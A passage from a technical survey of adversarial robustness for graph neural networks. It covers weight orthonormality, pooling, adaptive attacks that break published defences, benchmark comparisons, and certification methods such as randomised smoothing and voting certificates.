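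Shrinking all the weights would lower the bound without making predictions harder to change, because the differences between class scores would shrink too. It is better to stop the weights from stretching some directions much more than others. An orthonormal matrix, whose singular values all equal one, cannot amplify an attacker's change, and it preserves distances within the directions it uses.

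*Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in GCORN, a GCN with nearly orthonormal weights. The paper bounds the probability that a random permitted change moves the output by more than a chosen amount. The one-layer argument above holds for every permitted change, so it also covers the worst one. It also fits the design more directly, because the paper's theorem uses two other matrix norms, which can exceed one for an orthonormal matrix.

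GCORN adjusts the weights each time the network runs during training. It first scales $W$ so that no singular value is too large, then repeats a correction whose simplest form is

$$W \leftarrow W\Big(I+\tfrac{1}{2}(I-W^\top W)\Big)$$

Each iteration replaces every singular value $s$ with $s(3-s^2)/2$, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, and then almost exactly one. The amount of computation depends on the width of the layers, not on the size of the graph.

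The table shows accuracy under a white-box gradient attack on the node features. Parseval regularisation is an older method that also pushes weights towards orthonormality.

| Dataset | GCN | Parseval regularisation | GCORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 54.1% | 68.6% | 71.1% |
| CiteSeer | 52.3% | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| PubMed | 66.1% | 68.9% | 72.3% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 67.5% | 67.6% | 68.1% |

On Cora and CiteSeer, Parseval regularisation alone achieved most of GCORN's gain over the GCN, which suggests that nearly orthonormal weights matter more there than how a method enforces them. On PubMed, it achieved less than half of the gain (2.8 of 6.2 points), so GCORN's own procedure seems to help as well. On ogbn-arxiv, the GCN was already almost as accurate as GCORN.

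GCORN also helped against edge attacks, although it does not filter edges. After Metattack changed 10% of the edges in Cora, GCORN was 77.3% accurate, compared with 73.0% for a GCN and 74.4% for GNNGuard. On PubMed it reached 71.8%, above the GCN's 60.7% but below GNNGuard's 84.8%. Controlling the weights can therefore help without edge filtering, but it does not replace filtering on every graph. No component in G-RNA's search space directly controls weight norms.

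The bounds cannot yet rank different types of GNN. Abbahaddou and colleagues' bound for GIN is proportional to $BL\Delta_G+\epsilon$, where $B$ limits the size of the features and $\Delta_G$ is the highest degree in the graph. When $\epsilon=0$, the input is unchanged and so the output cannot change, but the bound is still positive. It is therefore too loose for small attacks, and comparing it with the GCN's bound would not show which network is more robust.

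### The effect of initial weights

Weight norms depend on training as well as on the architecture. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) derives an upper bound that connects the robustness of GCN and GIN to their initial weights and the number of training epochs. In its experiments, some ways of choosing the initial weights produced more robust models than others.

The sensitivity bound suggests why. Suppose gradient descent takes $T$ steps of size $\alpha$ and no gradient has a norm above $G$. The final weights then satisfy

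$$\|W_T\| \le \|W_0\| + \alpha T G$$

Large initial weights and long training both raise this limit. An untrained network may be stable but is useless, so this is not a reason to stop training early. The limit does not account for regularisation or the possibility that training reduces the weights.

Two layers with equally robust message-passing rules may still differ in robustness because their software initialises weights differently by default. Averaging over ten runs doesn't remove this difference, because every run of a given layer uses the same initialisation rule. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues varied that rule, so some of the effects they attribute to architecture may come from initialisation.

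### Pooling in graph classification

Some tasks require a prediction for a whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. After message passing, the network must then combine all its node representations into one vector, an operation called pooling. Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling*, extend the sensitivity bound to this step. With $P$ for the product of the weight norms, their bounds for a GCN under feature changes are

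$$\text{sum: } \epsilon P\sum_u \hat{w}_u, \qquad \text{average: } \frac{\epsilon P}{n}\sum_u \hat{w}_u, \qquad \text{maximum: } \epsilon P\sqrt{\min(n,d)}\,\max_u \hat{w}_u$$

where $n$ is the number of nodes and $d$ is the length of each representation. If a graph has 20 nodes with $\hat{w}_u=1$, and $P=1$, $d=16$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the limits are 2, 0.1 and 0.4.

Sum pooling appears more sensitive than average pooling partly because its output is larger. If all graphs have 20 nodes, the sum is 20 times the average and appears 20 times as sensitive, but the final classifier can cancel this factor. In the experiments, average pooling had no consistent advantage. Under a gradient attack on features, the sum was more accurate on two datasets, the average was more accurate on two others, and they tied on the fifth.

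Ennadir and colleagues propose RS-Pool, which represents a graph by the dominant singular vector of its matrix of node representations. This vector is the main direction the representations share. If the largest singular value is well above the second, a small change to the matrix barely changes the vector. If the two values are close, the vector can change a lot, and the bound on that change becomes very weak.

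The tests of RS-Pool used a two-layer GCN and let attackers change up to 30% of each graph's edges. On D&D, a set of protein graphs, RS-Pool was 30.4% accurate under a gradient attack, compared with 16.6% for the next-best method and 6.7% for sum pooling. Its clean accuracy of 74.6% was close to sum pooling's 75.1%. The improvement under attack is large, but D&D has only two classes, so even RS-Pool did worse than random guessing. On PROTEINS, another set of protein graphs, RS-Pool was 51.9% accurate and the next-best method 48.5%.

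These results concern architecture more directly than most of the others, because every pooling method used the same message-passing layers and hyperparameters. They do not apply to node classification on a citation or payment graph, because that task needs no pooling over the whole graph.

### Graph transformers

Graph transformers rely less on fixed neighbourhoods. Attention determines which nodes exchange information, and the model learns about the graph's structure partly from positional encodings, which are numbers that describe each node's position in the graph. Changing one edge can alter the encodings of many nodes. It can also shorten the distance between two nodes by several steps at once, so an attacker cannot simply use the gradient with respect to a fraction of an edge.

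*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) replaces these operations with smooth approximations so that an adaptive attack can use gradients. The study covers five transformers, with encodings based on random walks, distances and the graph's spectrum. Under attack, the transformers were extremely fragile in many settings but more robust in others. With ordinary training, neither transformers nor traditional GNNs were clearly more robust.

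The difference was much clearer with adversarial training, where models train on attacked graphs. Transformers could then become significantly more robust than GNNs with fixed message passing, which the study attributes to their ability to learn to change how nodes exchange information. An architecture's advantage may therefore appear only with suitable training. G-RNA trains its supernet on the clean graph alone, so it could easily miss that advantage even if its search space included transformers.

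## Do the defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Most of the results so far come from transfer attacks computed on an undefended GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that such tests overstate robustness. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven well-known ones before running any experiments. They then designed an adaptive attack for each and found that none was as robust as originally claimed.

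In image classification, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting attacks, and Athalye and colleagues broke seven of the nine defences they studied. Adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows the defence, then became standard for images, but hardly anyone used them for graphs.

### How the adaptive tests worked

The seven defences were Jaccard filtering, low-rank approximation, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard, RGCN, the Soft Median with graph diffusion, and GRAND. GRAND randomly hides node features during training and penalises inconsistent predictions. The attacker knew the model, its weights, the data and the defence, and could change any edges within the budget.

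Mujkanovic and colleagues ran global and targeted attacks, each as evasion and as poisoning, on Cora ML and CiteSeer. The global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. For the targeted attacks, they picked 120 nodes per data split, each with one to 25 links, and allowed up to twice as many changes as the target had links.

Many defences did badly with their published settings. To judge them fairly, the researchers tuned each one to be more robust without losing clean accuracy, and tuned the plain GCN the same way.

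They adjusted existing attacks to each defence and added two of their own. Meta-PGD computes gradients through training and uses them in projected gradient descent, so unlike Metattack it can revise its earlier choices. Greedy brute force tries every possible flip near the target on the defended model itself and keeps the most harmful one. It needs no gradients, and it was often the best targeted attack. At each budget, they counted only the strongest attack they had found, choosing from attacks made for other defences as well.

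### The area above the baseline

A single budget can flatter one defence and penalise another. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore summarise global attacks by an area that covers all relevant budgets:

$$\text{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

Here $c(b)$ is the model's accuracy under the strongest attack with budget $b$, and $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of a baseline that ignores the graph's edges. The integral stops at $b_0$, the budget at which the two accuracies are equal, because beyond it the model's owner would do better to use the baseline. The result is scaled so that the baseline scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%.

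Suppose the baseline is 60% accurate and a defended model is 80% accurate on the clean graph. If a transfer attack lowers the model's accuracy linearly to 60% at a budget of 10%, the area above the baseline is $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 20\times 10 = 100$ before scaling. If an adaptive attack does the same at a budget of 6%, the area is 60, which is 40% smaller.

The measure also penalises a defence that becomes stable by giving up clean accuracy. A model that ignores all edges scores zero, even though edge attacks cannot change its predictions. For targeted attacks, which changed almost every prediction within the largest budget, the researchers used the area under the whole curve instead.

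### What the attacks found

Adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40% on average compared with transfer attacks from a GCN, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The drop from the results in the original papers may be larger still, because the global transfer attacks used here were the best of several and so probably stronger than usual.

Under global attacks, almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others were about as robust as the GCN. GRAND and the Soft Median kept an advantage in some settings, but it was smaller than their papers had reported. GRAND did better on CiteSeer than on Cora ML. The accuracy of low-rank approximation fell below 24% on Cora ML after the attacker changed 2% of the edges.

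These figures are upper bounds on robustness, as with any attack. The bound for the GCN is probably tighter, because several groups have spent years refining attacks on GCNs, while the attacks on the defences were new. Better attacks could therefore make the defences look even worse compared with the GCN.

The defences that were most accurate on clean graphs also tended to be the most robust. Xie and colleagues, however, included the constant $\lambda$ in G-RNA on the assumption that accuracy and robustness trade off, and they saw this when they varied $\lambda$. Seven defences are too few to settle whether there is a trade-off, and Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge that stronger defences might show one.

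### Why a fixed filter fails

Breaking Jaccard filtering took about half an hour of work. The filter decides whether to keep an edge by comparing the features of its two endpoints, and an attacker who changes only edges cannot affect that decision. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the filter and $\delta$ a set of added edges that all pass it. Then

$$\mathcal{D}(A+\delta) = \mathcal{D}(A) + \delta$$

The filter removes none of the attacker's edges, so attacking the defended model is the same as attacking an ordinary GCN on the filtered graph. The only difference is that the attacker has fewer edges to choose from, so the defence works only if those edges do much less damage.

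The list is still long. If words occurred at random, two papers with 20 and 15 words from Cora's vocabulary of 1,433 would have about a 19% chance of sharing at least one. At that rate, about 700,000 of Cora's 3.7 million pairs of nodes would pass a filter that requires one shared word. The real number is higher because some words are more common than others.

Many of these edges are harmful. In the strongest attacks on Jaccard filtering, the changed edges linked nodes of different classes about as often as in attacks on a plain GCN. A shared word is evidently weak evidence that two papers share a topic. A stricter threshold would leave the attacker fewer options, but it would also delete more genuine edges.

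The argument applies to any fixed property that separates clean edges from adversarial ones. *GPromptShield* (2026) also points out that an attacker can choose edges that preserve the property. It describes an alternative by Li and colleagues, who train a detector on adversarial edges to recognise anything unlike the original graph. This does not rely on one hand-picked property, but an attacker who knows the detector can still look for edges it accepts.

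### Defences that took longer to break

Low-rank approximation took three days. Its gradients are unstable, so Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced it during the attack with

$$A_r + \delta \circ W, \qquad W_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ii}+P_{jj})$$

where $A_r$ is the low-rank version of the clean graph, $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, and $P$ projects onto the patterns that the defence keeps. $W_{ij}$ estimates how much of a new edge survives.

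Suppose a graph consists of two hubs with 20 neighbours each, and the defence approximates the adjacency matrix using its four largest singular values. The approximation gives a value of 1 to an added link between the hubs, but only 0.05 to an added link between a neighbour of one hub and a neighbour of the other. Because the defence suppresses links between nodes with few neighbours, an attacker who knows this connects nodes that already have very many links. The strongest attacks mostly did this.

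The first graph changes found against Pro-GNN worked only if the defender trained with the same random seed as the attacker. The researchers solved this by attacking several copies of the model trained with different seeds. To save time, they left the low-rank term out when computing the attack. They also started the search from changes that had worked against a GCN.

GNNGuard drops edges between nodes with a similarity below 0.1, which can leave the attacker without a gradient for those edges. The researchers rearranged this step so that every edge had a gradient. The resulting attacks linked nodes with very similar features and deleted more edges than attacks on most other models. The researchers tested the final changes on the complete defence in every case.

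### A benchmark with a less informed attacker

Ngo and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about GNNGuard. Their benchmark covers seven targeted attacks, nine defences and six graphs. It took 453,461 training runs, mostly to tune the models. The attacker is gray-box and may make one to five changes per target.

One of the attacks, L¹D-RND, is a baseline that uses no model. It picks at random whether to add or delete an edge. To add one, it samples nodes at random and links the target to the sampled node with the most links. To delete one, it samples the target's neighbours and removes the link to the one whose surroundings have the largest feature values. It attacked 50 nodes in Cora in 0.2 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for Nettack.

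The table shows the share of targets that each model misclassified after one change, in an evasion attack.

| Graph | GCN, Nettack | GCN, L¹D-RND | GNNGuard, Nettack | GNNGuard, L¹D-RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 29.6% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| CiteSeer | 28.1% | 15.2% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| PubMed | 33.7% | 10.9% | 2.9% | 6.5% |

GNNGuard was the best defence on these graphs. Averaged over all seven attacks, both timings and the three graphs, it misclassified 5.5% of targets after one change and 17.6% after five.

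But Nettack misled a GCN on roughly two to three times as many targets as the simple baseline did. Against GNNGuard, it did about as well as the baseline on Cora and CiteSeer and worse on PubMed, so its method of choosing edges was of little use there. GNNGuard may leave no good edges to attack, or Nettack may choose the wrong ones because it doesn't take GNNGuard into account. The adaptive attacks favour the second explanation.

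Jaccard filtering did badly in the benchmark, even though the attackers did not know about it. It misclassified 24.8% of targets after one change and 50.9% after five, while four undefended models averaged 27.8% and 52.2%. However, Ngo and colleagues describe the filter as deleting edges above the similarity threshold, which is the reverse of the original rule. This is probably a slip in the text, but if the code did the same, the benchmark did not test the real filter.

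### Target choice and model tuning

Researchers usually select targets by classification margin or at random. Ngo and colleagues used 50 targets per experiment and chose 20 of them by degree, the 10 with the most links and the 10 with the fewest. Including degree lowered the attacks' success rates by 9.8 percentage points on average. The drop was 26 points for PR-BCD against a GCN on PubMed with three changes.

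On Cora, three strong attacks misled undefended models on 88% of nodes with one link and 6% of those with 14. The earlier averaging example predicts such a gap when the attacker has the same budget for every target. When Mujkanovic and colleagues instead made the budget proportional to degree, the gap disappeared. An attacker needs more changes to mislead a well-connected node, so whether it counts as robust depends on how the budget is defined.

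Tuning a model's settings for clean validation accuracy, as an owner normally would, changed the attacks' success rates by about five points on average. On Cora and CiteSeer, the tuned models were usually more vulnerable than models with fixed settings. This supports the earlier concern that selecting for clean accuracy can favour fragile designs. The GCN in this benchmark may therefore be easier for GNNGuard to beat than the one Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned for robustness.

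Unlike the area measure, the benchmark's measure does not penalise low clean accuracy, because it counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack. On Chameleon, a heterophilous network of Wikipedia pages, GNNGuard scored 0% misclassification after deleting every edge. Deleting the edges had turned it into a structure-blind baseline, which would score about zero on the area measure.

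### Which attacker is realistic?

The two studies differ in so many ways that their results need not conflict.

| | Mujkanovic and colleagues | Ngo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Everything, including the defence | Graph and labels |
| Goal | One node or the whole test set | One node |
| Budget | Up to 15% of edges, or twice the target's degree | One to five changes |
| Models tuned for | Robustness at the same clean accuracy | Clean accuracy |
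| Result | Area over many budgets | Share of targets misclassified |

GNNGuard can resist an attack designed for a GCN and still fail against one designed for GNNGuard itself. Ngo and colleagues chose the less informed attacker because they considered it more realistic. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that a model which survives a fully informed attacker is less likely to have weaknesses that anyone else can find, and that the burden of proof lies with whoever proposes a defence.

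An attacker may also need much less than full knowledge. A fraudster who suspects that a payment company filters out links between dissimilar accounts can send his payments to accounts that resemble his own. If he can see the model's scores for many trial changes, he can search for one that works by brute force, without knowing how the defence works. Changes computed against one defence sometimes work well against others, and those computed against Pro-GNN transferred especially well.

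In other respects, both studies assume too powerful an attacker. Bahi points out that real adversaries may not be able to change any edge they like, so attacks matter more in some applications than in others. The fraudster cannot see every payment in the network or create payments between strangers. He also cannot delete past payments, and deletions were unusually effective against GNNGuard.

The most useful test for the payment company would probably limit which edges the attacker can change but assume that he has a good idea of how the defence works, because hiding a published defence is harder than protecting the transaction records. A general claim that an architecture is robust still needs the stricter test.

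### Adaptive tests in 2025 and 2026

Adaptive tests still seem to be rare. Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD directly on two defences, RGCN and ElasticGNN, and found little difference from computing the changes on a GCN and transferring them. In some cases the direct attack was weaker. In an evasion attack on Cora with two changes per target, it misled RGCN on 49.3% of targets, compared with 58.0% for the transferred attack.

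An attacker who knows the defence can reuse the transferred changes, so a well-designed adaptive attack should never do worse than they do. The direct attack must have missed available changes. Running a standard attack on the defended model is therefore not enough to test the defence, and the small difference is weak evidence that knowing the defence doesn't matter.

The adaptive test by Wang and colleagues is more demanding, because the attacker changed 25% of the edges after the researchers' diffusion model had added its artificial nodes. One version of the attack treated the enlarged graph as fixed, and another also calculated how its changes would affect edge selection. The artificial nodes still helped, but the attack seems to have relied on Metattack's surrogate and not on SG-GSR, so it may have missed edges that SG-GSR's cleaning would not remove.

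### The missing test of searched architectures

Xie and colleagues tested G-RNA only with Metattack and Nettack, which compute their changes on GCN-type surrogate models without a filter. All five architectures they list begin with Jaccard filtering, the defence that took half an hour to break. G-RNA's threshold is so low that an edge usually passes the filter if its two nodes share one word.

An attacker would not need to know which architecture the search had selected. The first mask was the same on all five graphs, so an attacker could guess it. An attacker who had the graph and the labels could also run the search and attack the networks it returned.

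A proper adaptive test of a searched network would have to:

1. Add only edges that pass the first-layer filter, while allowing any deletions.
2. Compute gradients on the searched network itself, including its message weights and layer aggregator. For the CiteSeer design, which also uses GNNGuard, the attack would need to relax the hard threshold and restore it for the final evaluation.
3. For poisoning, calculate the effect of each change through that network's training, using several random seeds and some starting points from attacks on other models.
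4. Use a loss based on the classification margin, tune the attack, and keep the strongest result at each budget, including transferred ones.
5. Tune a GCN, a GCN with Jaccard filtering and a structure-blind baseline equally well, and compare the areas.

No one seems to have published such a test. *Efficient Multiplayer Battle Game Optimizer for Adversarial Robust Neural Architecture Search* (2024), which describes G-RNA under the name G-NAS, uses a benchmark for image-network searches that includes four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. There seems to be no similar benchmark for GNNs found by architecture search.

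The closest evidence on the filter is discouraging. Mujkanovic and colleagues built a version that uses cosine similarity to handle the real-valued features of ogbn-arxiv, and attacked it with PR-BCD. The filtered GCN resisted the transfer attack to some extent, but did slightly worse than a plain GCN under the adaptive attack. They used only one random seed. G-RNA's later layers might still help, especially in the PubMed network. Its single layer can give a node's own features a separate weight, which added edges do not reduce.

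If the owner has only a poisoned graph, an attacker might also target the search by choosing changes that lead it to select a weak architecture. This would take a lot of computation, because the attacker would have to predict the result of a whole search for each set of changes.

Mujkanovic and colleagues provide a much easier first check by publishing the altered graphs from their attacks as a unit test for new defences. If any of these graphs removes a defence's advantage over a GCN, the defence is not robust in the worst case. The collection includes graphs made to get past Jaccard filtering. Its Cora ML dataset, with 2,485 nodes and 1,433 features, appears to be the largest connected part of Cora, so someone could retrain G-RNA's Cora network on these graphs with little extra work.

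Passing the unit test would not prove that the network is robust. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the attack designed for a particular model did more damage to it than any attack transferred from another model. Low-rank approximation would have partly passed the test if the collection had left out the graphs made specifically to attack it.

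## What can be proved about a perturbed graph?

A certificate, unlike a failed attack, proves that no change within a stated budget can alter a prediction. Xie and colleagues leave certificates out of scope, so everything known about the robustness of G-RNA's networks comes from attacks.

### What a certificate states

Suppose a model assigns class $c$ to node $v$. A certificate against edge changes proves that

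$$f_\theta(A',X)_v = c \quad \text{for every } A' \in \Phi(A)$$

where $\Phi(A)$ again contains every graph within the budget. This says nothing about whether $c$ is correct. If a model classifies a fraudster as honest, the certificate guarantees that it will keep making that mistake. It may also cover graphs on which the correct answer has changed, which is the over-robustness described earlier.

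Researchers measure both the certified ratio, which is the share of nodes whose predictions have a certificate, and certified accuracy, which is the share whose predictions are both certified and correct. A model that gives every node the same class has a certified ratio of 100%, but its certified accuracy is the share of nodes in that class.

A prediction without a certificate may still be safe, because most methods calculate a conservative bound that some safe predictions don't meet. A certificate also covers only the changes it specifies, so a proof about changes to features doesn't apply to changes to edges.

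A model that ignores the edges, such as an MLP, has a certified accuracy equal to its clean accuracy at every edge budget. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, therefore call an edge certificate trivial if its certified accuracy is below that of an MLP. The table shows the clean accuracies they measured with 30% of the labels.

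| Model | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 74.0% | 70.4% | 67.8% | 73.1% |
| GCN | 78.8% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 83.7% |
| APPNP | 85.1% | 72.3% | 83.4% | 87.5% |

Even a perfect edge certificate for this GCN would gain less than five points over the MLP on Cora-ML and nothing on CiteSeer.

### Convex relaxation: bounding the worst margin

The earliest certificate for GNNs, from Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, covers changes to binary features in an evasion attack. The edges stay fixed. The attacker may change at most $Q$ entries in total and at most $q$ at any one node. For a node with predicted class $y$, the method looks for the smallest margin over another class $c$:

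$$m_c = \min_{X'}\ \big[g(X')_y - g(X')_c\big]$$

If $m_c$ is positive for every other class, no permitted change can alter the prediction.

Finding the exact minimum is too slow, because the changes are discrete and the network contains ReLU functions, which turn negative inputs into zero. Zügner and Günnemann therefore let the attacker change a fraction of a feature, and let each ReLU return any value in a small triangle around the true one. Suppose the permitted changes can move a neuron's input anywhere between −1 and 3. At an input of 1, the true output is 1, but the relaxed problem allows anything from 1 to 1.5. If an attacker with this extra freedom cannot make the margin negative, the real one can't either.

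The relaxed problem is a linear program, and any trial solution to its dual, a companion problem, gives a valid lower bound on the margin. A standard trial solution takes about as much computation as running the network once per class. On Cora-ML, using it instead of the best solution lowered the largest certifiable budget by only about half a change per node. The method also produces a set of feature changes. If they flip the real GCN's prediction, they prove that the node is vulnerable. At any budget, at most 30% of nodes remained undecided.

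The bound is differentiable, so a model can also train on it. Zügner and Günnemann add a penalty to the usual loss whenever a node's guaranteed margin is below a target $M$:

$$\sum_{c \ne y} \max(0,\ M - m_c)$$

For labelled nodes, $M$ corresponds to a worst-case probability of 90% for the correct class. For unlabelled nodes, the target is 60% because the predicted class may be wrong. The table shows the share of nodes with a certificate against 12 feature changes and the accuracy on unlabelled nodes.

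| Dataset | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, robust training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 83% | 83% |
| CiteSeer | 17% | 76% | 67% | 68% |
| PubMed | 15% | 63% | 86% | 86% |

On CiteSeer, robust training more than quadrupled the certified share of nodes without changing the architecture or reducing accuracy. However, the certified share includes nodes that the model classifies incorrectly. On Cora-ML, the robust model classified about 85% of all nodes correctly, including those with labels, but 91% had certificates, so at least 6% of the nodes were certified with a wrong prediction.

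The method's main weakness is that it leaves out edges. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) also certifies GCNs, using abstract interpretation, which calculates the range of values each step of a program can produce. Its operations are differentiable too, so they can be used in robust training.

For changes to edges, some verifiers use a solver to check whether a successful attack exists. The leading ones translate the network and the attack budget into constraints for a powerful general solver. In *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) instead use faster solvers that run in polynomial time but may leave a case undecided. They report that their tool, Roblight, improves on earlier verifiers for several types of GNN. Such a tool can certify an unmodified network,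 whereas the edge certificates below apply only to a modified classifier.

### Randomised smoothing: a vote over random graphs

Randomised smoothing works with any GNN because it uses only the model's predictions. In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) create many random versions of the graph, classify each one, and return the most common class. The guarantee applies to this majority vote rather than to the original GNN, and it covers evasion attacks that change edges, features or both.

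Suppose the random noise only deletes edges, each with a probability of 0.6, and 95% of the random graphs give an account the class "honest". An attacker adds one link. The noise deletes that link 60% of the time, and the result is then a random version of the clean graph. The share of "honest" votes is therefore at least

$$0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.57$$

This is more than half, so one added link cannot change the vote. With two added links, the guaranteed share is $0.6^2 \times 0.95 = 0.34$, which is less than half, so the certificate fails.

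Deleted links are easier to cover. If the attacker deletes $d$ links, the random versions of his graph are the same as those random versions of the clean graph in which the noise happened to delete the same links. These make up $0.6^d$ of the total. In the worst case they include all the votes for other classes, so the share of "honest" votes is at least

$$1 - \frac{0.05}{0.6^d}$$

This is 61% for four deletions and 36% for five. The same noise therefore certifies four deletions but only one addition, although attackers mostly add edges.

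The full method also adds random edges, at a separate and much lower rate, because a single rate for deletions and additions would add too many. Bojchevski and colleagues calculated that flipping each entry of Cora-ML's adjacency matrix with a probability of 1% would give each node about 28 random edges, compared with an average of six real ones. Separate rates also improved certificates for features. With a single rate of 10%, the certificates for a GCN covered an average of 2.0 deleted or 2.0 added words. With rates of 60% for deletions and 1% for additions, they covered an average of 10.0 deletions or 3.4 additions. Clean accuracy varied by at most two points between noise settings.

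There are too many random graphs to check them all, so Bojchevski and colleagues estimate the vote from a million samples and use a cautious lower limit. The guarantee holds with 99% confidence. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of samples, though each run of the network classifies every node at once. They conclude that none of the models they tested is really robust to edge changes, and that added edges are the hardest case.

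Certificates for edge deletions are still useful if an attacker has already added edges to the graph. Deleting those edges recovers the clean graph, so a certificate that covers enough deletions proves that the model would have made the same prediction on the clean graph. This does not help if the model was also trained on the tampered graph, because the proof assumes fixed weights.

### Collective certificates: one attack on many nodes

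The certificates so far treat each node separately, which understates robustness to a global attack. Suppose 100 accounts are far apart in a payment network and each prediction withstands two changes but not three. No single account can be certified against a budget of 30 changes. But if each change can affect only one of these accounts, the attacker can flip at most ten predictions, so at least 90 stay the same.

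An attacker has to choose one altered graph for all the nodes, and in a GNN each change affects only nearby predictions. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) uses these two facts to combine the certificates of individual nodes into a limit on how many predictions one set of changes can flip. The method works with any architecture and any base certificate, and it gave much stronger results than methods that let the attacker use a different graph for each node.

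The guarantee covers how many predictions survive, but not which ones. The payment company could use it to work out how far its overall accuracy might fall, but it does not protect any particular account. The guarantee also weakens when a single change can affect many nodes, as in a dense graph or a deep network.

### Voting certificates: splitting the graph

Voting certificates use subgraphs that share no edges instead of random samples, so their guarantee is certain. AGNNCert, which Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, developed for evasion attacks, works as follows:

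1. A hash function, which converts the names of an edge's endpoints into a fixed number, assigns each edge to one of $T$ subgraphs.
2. One trained GNN classifies the target node in every subgraph.
3. The class with the most votes wins.

Adding or deleting an edge alters only one subgraph, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose there are 53 subgraphs, and an account gets 41 votes for "honest" and 12 for "fraudulent". Each successful change takes one vote from the leader and gives it to the other class, which reduces the lead by two. After 14 changes the result is still 27 to 26. A fifteenth could reverse it. In general the vote withstands

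$$M = \left\lfloor \frac{c_a - c_b - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, where $c_a$ and $c_b$ are the vote counts of the two leading classes, and $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

Li and Wang's second way of splitting the graph deals with fake accounts. It treats each link as two one-way links and puts all of a node's outgoing links in the same subgraph. A fake account can then change only one vote, however many links it creates.

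The AGNNCert paper reports a certified accuracy of about 70% against 200 changes, and a clean accuracy on Cora-ML of 70%, compared with 73% for a GCN. The method's running time grows with the number of subgraphs. Testing on Cora-ML took 7.4 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for an undefended GCN and 28 minutes for a smoothing method for injected nodes. On PubMed, AGNNCert took 45 seconds and the smoothing method took almost 17 hours.

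But AGNNCert may hardly use the edges. An account with five links can have a link in at most five of the 53 subgraphs. In the other 48 it is isolated, and the GNN receives the same features each time, so those votes must agree. Only an account with at least 12 links can get a result of 41 to 12. For any node with fewer than $T/2$ links, the outcome is what the GNN predicts from the node's own features. Surviving 200 changes requires a lead of at least 400 votes, and so at least 400 subgraphs, while the average node in Cora-ML has 5.6 links.

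The natural baseline is an MLP, which classifies each node from its own features and ignores the graph structure, and it is hard to beat here. Li and Wang's proof relies on an isolated node being unable to affect other nodes, so it does not seem to cover changes to the target's own features. Any other attack in their threat model leaves an MLP's prediction unchanged, whatever the budget. In tests by Gosch, Chen and colleagues, an MLP was 74.0% accurate on Cora-ML, although they used a different data split.

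### Votes between separately trained models

Li and Wang acknowledge that AGNNCert may not work if the attack happens before training, because every vote would come from the same poisoned model. One remedy is to train a separate model on each part of the data, so that a poisoned edge or label affects only one model and can change only one vote. PGNNCert, from *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025), uses this method against changes to edges, nodes and features, and its guarantee also holds with certainty.

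Gosch, Chen and colleagues reran PGNNCert with its published code and data splits, using 60 parts because more parts needed too much memory. Its certified accuracy against edge changes was below that of an MLP on every dataset. They were promoting a rival method, but the result is plausible because splitting a sparse graph leaves each model with little to learn from. Splitting the CIFAR-10 image dataset into 1,000 parts leaves 50 training images in each, and the vote is still 50% accurate against 392 false labels. Splitting the 843 training labels of Cora-ML into 80 parts leaves about ten in each, for seven classes, and the vote was close to 40% accurate, compared with 78.8% for one GCN trained on all the labels.

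Their own method, ST-GPA, fills in the missing data separately for each part. To guard against false labels, it spreads the few labels in a part along the edges and keeps the 50 most confident predictions per class as extra labels. It then trains a GNN, adds that GNN's most confident predictions in the same way, and trains the final model. To guard against false edges, it splits the edges instead of the labels and adds artificial edges between nodes that a first GNN confidently puts in the same class. No part uses another part's data, so a change still affects only one vote. The hash function uses node features, so the attacker must not be able to alter them.

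This usually restored clean accuracy to between 70% and 80%, and certified accuracy fell more slowly as the budget grew. With 80 parts, the certificates can cover at most 40 false labels, and with 800 parts, at most 400 changed edges. Training the label version on Cora-ML took 6.4 seconds per part on one older graphics card, or about eight and a half minutes for all 80. The edge version did not scale to ogbn-arxiv. Both versions need homophily, and on artificial graphs they began to help when 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class.

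The edge certificates deserve some caution because the final models learn mostly from a graph that another model built from features and labels. When Cora-ML's 7,981 edges are split into 800 parts, each model gets about ten real edges, and the artificial ones can outnumber the original graph's edges by up to 20 to one. The same procedure with no real edges would be immune to every edge attack and might be almost as accurate. Gosch, Chen and colleagues found that they could keep increasing the number of parts with little loss, as one would expect if the real edges contributed little. Comparing ST-GPA with a version that starts from an empty graph would show how much the real edges add.

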